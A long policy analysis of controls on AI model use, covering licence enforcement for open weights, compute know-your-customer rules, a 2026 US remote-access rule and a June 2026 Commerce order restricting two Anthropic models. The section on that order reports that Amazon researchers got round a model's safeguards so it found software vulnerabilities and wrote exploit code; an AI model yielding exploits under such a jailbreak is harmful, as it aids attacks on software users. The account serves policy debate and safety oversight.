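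Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Journalists discovered such use in papers that the researchers had published under their own names; Meta had not detected it through its licence. A military laboratory that published nothing would probably have gone unnoticed.

Attribution was easy in this case, but Meta had no practical way to stop the use. Terminating the licence would not have deleted the files, and a Chinese military institute had little reason to fear a contract claim under California law, which governs the licence.

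The harm may have been small. The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, called a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of words or parts of words in ordinary training data. The papers did not show that anyone had deployed ChatBIT. The case is therefore better evidence about the licence than about China's military strength.

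Days later, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama for military work. Its ban on military use had applied to everyone, but now it depended on who the user was.

### Has anyone enforced a use restriction?

There appears to be no public case of a developer suing to enforce a use restriction in a model licence. Developers may have sent private warnings that worked, so the lack of cases does not prove that the terms have no effect. A large company with a legal department will often avoid a model whose licence forbids its intended use.

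The closest precedents concern copying. When the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown requests to websites that helped people download them. Some links came down, but copies kept circulating. In Germany, the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, sued the software company ChessBase for selling products based on their code without meeting the licence's conditions. Under a 2022 settlement, ChessBase agreed to stop selling those products for a year.

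The Stockfish developers could examine a product on public sale, and the seller was a company in a country whose courts would hear the claim. Meta had neither advantage with ChatBIT. A recruiter who privately runs a downloaded model to rank applicants can be sued as easily as the seller in the Stockfish case, but the model's developer has no product to examine.

### Websites and hosted copies

Most people get open weights from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. These sites can remove a model or make users identify themselves and accept its terms before downloading it. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist message board, but some people already had copies.

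Users can also move a model to another site. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removing a model makes it harder for casual users to find but has little effect on anyone who has saved the file.

Many businesses pay a cloud company to run open models for them, and that company can screen requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. It has less reason to do so, however, because a customer who loses an account can get the same model from a competitor the same day.

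### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an October 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed using this dependence. Companies that rent out computing power would verify the identity of customers above a set threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government, much as banks do. Egan and Heim argued that this could be more precise than chip controls, since a cloud company can cut off one customer at any time.

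In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

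BIS has since introduced customer checks through chip licensing instead. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of exports to China of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, that it would previously have refused by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that applicants must certify, among other things, that they have know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards. Exporters must also list any intended remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

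A January 2025 rule, described in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, required licences for some closed model weights but not for open ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed that control in November 2026. Published software is generally outside the Export Administration Regulations, so the catch-all rules in Part 744 do not normally apply to a public download.

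### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these rentals by August 2026. The resulting rule took effect on 19 November. BIS issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it or directed its writing, according to a BIS press release (2026).

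The end-use control on chips for data centres is now section 744.24 of the EAR. It applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers the chips knowing that they will provide "significant" computing power to customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a Singaporean middleman that it knows is serving a Chinese laboratory. BIS expects chip sellers and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

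Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's maximum speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total can be at one data centre or spread across several linked ones. Sites are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

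The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Japan buys 1,000 chips to serve a German carmaker and the carmaker leaves two years later, the operator may need a licence to rent most of the chips to a company in Shenzhen, even though the original sale was lawful. The same applies if another company has since taken over the chips. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building US chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply.

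Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording may reflect a limit on BIS's power. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm SemiAnalysis's work, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The licence requirement applies when chips move or their use changes, so an operator that simply keeps serving an existing customer may not trigger it. BIS's main hold over that operator could then be the operator's need for more chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

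### Converting the threshold into chips

BIS introduced TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its successor, the B200, about 2,250 trillion.

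- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 chips
- B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 chips

The Japanese operator could therefore rent 700 H100s to the Shenzhen company without a licence under section 744.24, but it would need one to rent 800. Two linked sites with 400 each would also exceed the threshold.

A data centre with 758 H100s is small by current standards. At one to two kilowatts per chip, it needs roughly 0.8 to 1.5 megawatts, far less than the 10 megawatts at which BIS's May 2025 guidance advised extra scrutiny. As chips get faster, fewer will be needed to reach the performance threshold, unless BIS raises it. US officials had the same difficulty with high-performance computers in the 1990s and kept raising the limit.

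A customer just below the threshold can still do a lot of training. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That would take about 153 days on 758 H800s. V3 is now old, and the largest training runs use far more computing power, so the threshold probably does slow a laboratory trying to match the newest models.

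### Telling a recommender from a language model

Most of the rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, but the exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on how the chips are used. These systems choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows each person. BIS exempts them because it considers them less of a threat to national security. To rely on the exemption, an operator has to know what the customer is doing with the chips.

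Some measurements could help:

| What the operator can measure | Running a recommender | Training a language model | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load during the day | Rises and falls with the number of shoppers or viewers | Stays high for weeks | A company also has to retrain its recommender, which produces a steady load |
| Traffic between chips | Many small lookups in large tables | Heavy, regular exchanges among all the chips | Some new recommenders are built much like language models |
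| Traffic with the outside | Constant small requests from an app | Large data transfers, with few requests from the public | One customer can run both jobs on the same chips |

The overlap between recommenders and language models is growing. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta, describes recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters, using a design related to the one behind language models. It would be hard to tell from power use or network traffic alone whether a developer was training such a system or a chatbot.

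The customer's business may not show how it will use the chips either. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest video recommenders and also develops the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba runs online shops and develops the Qwen models. Each company could truthfully say that it needs thousands of chips for recommendations and then use some of them for something else.

Suppose an exempt customer rents 2,000 H100s and diverts 30 per cent of their time to training a language model, mostly at night when fewer people are shopping. At 14,400 chip-hours a day, it would match the computing time used to train DeepSeek V3 in a little over six months. An operator might notice that the chips stay busy at night, but the customer could say it is retraining its recommender.

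The operator can ask for more evidence, such as how many people use the customer's app and how many chips its recommender normally needs. A shop with a million customers that wants 5,000 chips would be as suspicious as the bakery ordering lasers. But the operator also wants the rent, and a customer may refuse to explain its software just to protect trade secrets.

### What verification could show

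*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies can learn a lot without reading customers' data. Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and a company can use this to estimate the largest model the customer could have trained there. The records don't show what kind of model the customer trained or whether some of the training happened elsewhere.

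The time a chip takes to reply to a trusted server can show that it is probably still in Malaysia and not in Shenzhen. This location check could help catch smugglers, but it would not detect a Chinese laboratory renting the chip remotely, because the chip does not need to move.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct test in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep an account of its data and method. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training to check the account. The inspector could also tell a recommender from a language model, knowing what data the system was trained on.

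Shavit's method would require suitable chips, a cooperative customer and an inspector trusted with valuable secrets. Some newer chips, including the H100, can keep a customer's data encrypted during processing, so the operator cannot read it. Until operators can use something like Shavit's method, they will probably depend on customers' written statements, backed by billing records and occasional audits.

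### Early reactions

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. Separation would make compliance easier to check, but it could also help a customer spread its work over several unlinked sites, each below the threshold. The firm also advises these companies to comment on the threshold and the rules for adding up linked sites. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

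Splitting chips across unlinked sites would suit running a finished model better than training one. Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, whereas separate sites can each answer different users. Ten unlinked sites with 700 H100s each could together run a very large chatbot service. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them abroad.

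The rule has already affected the market. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, and says Nvidia told partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some of this may be due to the licence requirements BIS added in the same rule for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Nvidia had begun setting its own limits before the rule appeared. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A seller can check this in a customer's accounts, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to how its chips are used. A large company could meet the requirement and still rent thousands of chips to a Chinese laboratory.

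If data centres sell chips that they can no longer rent to Chinese customers, the buyers may be harder to monitor than the tenants were. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for sale after the rule, and that a firm called GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in sales. One vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. The sellers' accounts do not show how many of the chips came from data centres that had rented to Chinese customers.

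Much will depend on how strictly the US government applies the rule. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds contrast strong enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power with a more transactional approach to China. They think a policy between the two is more likely than either.

### Small-scale use

None of this does much to control how people use a model that is already public. Small models run on a laptop. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on two H100s, which have 160 gigabytes of memory between them. Two H100s are about 0.3 per cent of the threshold in section 744.24. Even a model with a trillion parameters can run on two servers with eight H100s each, which is about 2 per cent of the threshold.

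A foreign weapons laboratory could therefore download a model and run it on its own computers. If it rented two chips abroad instead, that would be far too few to trigger the new rule. The older weapons rules could still apply to a chip seller or a US person who knew the purpose, but the laboratory would have no reason to reveal that purpose.

The recruiter is easier to reach. A European agency that builds its own applicant-ranking tool on a downloaded model will generally have a provider's duties under the AI Act once the high-risk rules apply, including keeping records of how the system works. It has an address, assets and staff who can be questioned, and an authority can fine it without the model developer's help. But the authority first has to learn that the tool exists, probably from an employee, an audit or a rejected applicant who suspects that software made the decision.

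## What happened when the US applied an end-use rule to AI models?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order rested partly on an export rule about military intelligence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. It could do this because it hosted the models, whereas a provider can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export.

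### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, an executive order had directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release.

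At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export or transfer two of the company's models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. That evening the company disabled both models for all customers and announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

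In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He did not explain what had raised that risk. The trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

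The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model.

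In a letter dated 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the next day, and talks continued daily.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports, citing people close to the talks, that Fable 5's release was also getting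 closer.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, quickly report significant jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These measures addressed the reported weakness in Fable 5, but none of the published commitments required Anthropic to find out which users were foreign or worked for military intelligence. The licence requirement had depended on whether users were foreign, and its legal basis had depended partly on whether they worked for military intelligence.

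### A rule about military intelligence

The order was an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

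The order went far beyond the uses and countries in section 744.22. A Canadian accountant who wanted Fable 5 to summarise a lease needed a licence, and so did a British hospital and an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of provision odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern, but knows of no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person.

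Earlier is-informed letters were much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters that required chip companies to get licences for dealings with particular customers, mostly in China. A chip company that received one could stop shipping to those customers and keep selling to everyone else.

Section 4817 has no list of hostile countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. However, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that the section requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether Commerce had met those requirements.

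Licences could in principle have restored access for harmless foreign users, but the letter required an "individually-validated license". BIS processed about 45,000 applications in 2024, and at that pace one million applications would have taken about 22 years. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

### Is an answer an export?

Even a perfectly targeted order would have applied only to exports, and US law recognises two relevant kinds. An ordinary export is sending or taking a controlled item out of the country. A "deemed export" is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

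When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a prompt and get back an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Under BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing, this was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies widely relied on three of these opinions, the latest from 2014, and all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

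For a foreign person inside the United States, the question is whether access to the model counts as a "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access does not count because it does not reveal the underlying technology. An engineer who can open the weights file has probably received the technology, but a customer who asks Fable 5 for a recipe has learned nothing about how the model works. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling the customer's use a release is "a considerable stretch", and that without a release Commerce had no authority over foreign users on US soil.

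Commerce could reply that a model's answers do reveal something about it, since a rival can use them to train an imitation, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into nearly unreadable object code. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not create a release.

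The analogy is legally persuasive, but it understates the practical risk. Alibaba and other companies have copied Claude's answers on a large scale, which is a good reason to control bulk collection by competitors, but not to require a licence for a single question from a Canadian accountant.

Another theory treats each answer, rather than the model, as the export. The EAR's definition of technology covers information for developing, producing or using controlled items, whoever or whatever produced it. If Fable 5 gave a user in Moscow the information needed to build controlled hacking equipment, that answer could be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. Published information is exempt, but Just Security adds that a public model's answer to one person does not automatically count as "published". The answer may also combine facts in a way that no source had published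 before.

This theory fits the law better than the idea that access is a release, but it doesn't fit the order. The letter named two models but did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build. The order also covered answers that contain no controlled technology, such as a summary of a lease. It applied before anyone had asked a question, so it restricted access to answers that did not yet exist. Rozenshtein thinks concern about certain answers could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers.

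The control list also had no usable entry, because the Trump administration was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have used 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish technical thresholds for models of concern. Other developers could then have checked whether their models were close to those thresholds.

Sanctions law might have reached further in one respect, since the Treasury Department already restricts the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But the law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

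### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The vote on 12 January 2026 was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, not about people using AI models.

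Critics of the June order see the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power. Mayer Brown says the bill reflects a judgement in Congress that BIS needed more authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes write a bill to remove a doubt, and another House supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. A court would also give limited weight to a bill that only one chamber had passed.

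A separate Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), was introduced in December 2025 and is much narrower. It would cover fewer items, fewer users and only one kind of cloud service.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
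| Kind of access | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| User's location | Anywhere away from the item itself | Outside the United States |
| Risk the Secretary must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Would it have supported the June order? | Probably, if a model counts as an item | Almost certainly not |

The House bill would have removed most of the doubt about remote access, but it would not have made the order more selective, because Lutnick could still have restricted every foreign user after finding a serious risk. The Senate bill comes closer to an end-use control. Its examples of serious risk include training a model that automates cyberattacks but leave out defensive work such as reporting vulnerabilities. The bill would expire after ten years.

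The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS's November data-centre rule does not settle whether a prompt to an American model counts as an export.

### The case for acting anyway

The government had a serious risk to consider. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. A foreign intelligence service that got around those safeguards could gain abilities that Anthropic meant only for trusted partners, and Commerce could not know how long an attacker would need to do so. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, while an ordinary regulation can take months.

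A narrower order might also have achieved little. Chinese users already got Claude through resellers in other countries, so a licence requirement for China alone would have banned sales that Anthropic was not knowingly making. A worldwide requirement could stop the resellers too, though the reseller problem does not explain why Commerce also restricted foreign employees at American companies.

The argument depends heavily on how weak the safeguards were. Anthropic says that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the June changes and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the original safeguards that strong, the case for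 a worldwide ban looks weak. The government has not published the evaluation behind the order, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials knew of something worse than what Amazon reported.

Some critics suspected a motive other than security. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This evidence is circumstantial, and the two sides settled after about two and a half weeks of technical talks, which fits a genuine security concern at least as well. But Commerce had published no standard for comparing Anthropic's treatment with its competitors'.

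In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies. For example, it could have asked Anthropic to block certain security work for a week while the company fixed the classifier. According to Sacks, officials did ask for a fix first. But their fallback affected every foreign user, which was out of proportion to a technique for finding software flaws.

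### The lawsuit, the letter from Congress and the hearing

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

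The company dropped the suit after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Because the case ended early, Commerce could send another developer the same kind of letter without having to overcome an adverse ruling.

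The four members of Congress who questioned the procedure were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Their letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (2026), contained twelve questions. The members asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk, the technical tests behind the decision and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had judged all of them by the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June.

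S&P Global (2026) reports that the order had not gone through an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions do. This explains why BIS could act so quickly, but it means that nobody outside Commerce had to agree that the risk justified a worldwide ban.

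Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members asked who had done it, he pointed to CAISI. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies.

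Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary programme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June order therefore still affects developers after its withdrawal, because a company thinking of skipping the government's voluntary tests has to consider that it might receive a similar letter on launch day. Kessler also expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models.

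### Why everyone lost access

The order was supposed to leave Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking connections from abroad. To use invented numbers, if Fable 5 had 20 million US accounts and 4 per cent belonged to people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, Anthropic would still have been serving 800,000 foreign persons without a licence. Civil liability for export violations is strict, as Just Security notes, so the company could have been liable even if users had lied about their nationality.

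Business customers also posed a problem, because one account can serve thousands of employees. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that under such an order global firms might have to give lawyers and staff access to a tool based on their citizenship instead of their role. A bank in New York could not sort its employees by citizenship overnight either, and Anthropic would have had to trust what the bank reported.

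The 26 June exemption was workable because it named organisations. Anthropic could compare the list with its contracts and restore those customers' access. Since the exemption included their foreign employees, nobody had to check nationalities. This approach suits a few critical-infrastructure companies, but it doesn't help the millions of individual users, because officials will never list them.

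Anthropic also prepared for more identity checks. A revised privacy policy, which came to light on 16 June and was due to take effect on 8 July, allowed it to collect an image of a user's government-issued ID, the document number and the user's date of birth. PixelMind AI, a news site, interpreted this as a way for verified US citizens to regain access. That link is uncertain because Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide a week before the policy was due to take effect. The policy permits identity checks but does not require them for every account.

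The identity checks that Anthropic and OpenAI now require for advanced cybersecurity work cover far fewer people than a nationality check on every user would.

A general identity check would have let Anthropic apply the June order more selectively, but it would have been difficult to carry out. An American driver's licence usually does not prove citizenship, and a permanent resident with a foreign passport still counts as a US person under export law. Anthropic would also have had to collect and protect sensitive documents from millions of people who had done nothing suspicious.

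Even then, Anthropic would have known only which users were foreign. It could have kept serving Americans while still cutting off the Canadian accountant and the British hospital. To apply section 744.22 as BIS wrote it, Anthropic would have needed to know which users worked for military intelligence or were passing answers to someone who did. A Russian intelligence officer could get past a nationality check by using the account of an American accomplice with a genuine passport.

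## Should rules follow the use, the model or the developer?

The June order cited a military use, but it restricted two named models and covered every foreign person who might use them. Writers on AI policy disagree about what a law should target. Some would regulate what people do with AI, while others would regulate the most capable models or the few companies that build them.

### The case for rules on use

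Wang and colleagues want rules to depend on an AI system's use and effects, regardless of its underlying technology. A hiring rule of this kind can cover both a chatbot and an older scoring program equally, but it does not cover the chemistry tutor.

They also argue that such rules are harder to dodge, citing EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. These crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. A limit on the computing power used to train a model has a similar weakness, since it can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing power to train and catch a harmless climate model.

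*AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) takes a similar position from an industry perspective. Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, wants export rules to sort AI by risk level and intended use, with strict limits on military and surveillance models and looser ones on tools for medicine or climate science.

Rules on use can still burden a great deal of harmless work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses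 who sees the ad. Careful drafting can reduce this problem. The AI Act, for example, exempts some preparatory work.

### The case for rules on models

Anderljung and Korinek (2024) called for strong oversight, reporting requirements and risk management for the most advanced AI systems in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The main attraction of such rules is that a regulator can require tests and safeguards before release, without knowing what any customer intends. Even Wang and colleagues accept that this may be necessary when the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, because punishing somebody afterwards would not repair it.

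Most proposals for deciding which models to regulate use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes it as strongly correlated with a model's capabilities and fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who cannot afford the largest training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could use training compute to predict roughly how capable the next model would be, and prepare for it.

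Alongside its risk tiers for uses, the EU's AI Act regulates some models directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that could spread across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, whatever customers use them for.

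The threshold can miss an efficient model. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), an article on the race to build larger models, reports that DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

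- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the EU threshold, although V3 was one of the strongest open models when it appeared. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but then it has to judge the model's capabilities directly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to thresholds based on training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Models like it also perform better when given more computing time to answer, which a training threshold does not measure. Lawmakers would also have to settle awkward definitions, such as whether to count a failed training run or the computing power used to generate training data.

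A law could instead apply only to models with known dangerous properties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. BIS tries to counter the same incentive among exporters by telling them not to "self-blind".

### China's draft list

China has proposed a list-based control that would cover some AI models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (Announcement No. 48, reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The consultation ran until 15 November.

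Most entries in the catalogue have specific technical indicators, according to the commerce ministry's answers in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). One solar entry, for example, covers engineering technology for polysilicon production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The ministry says it will remove technologies as they become outdated.

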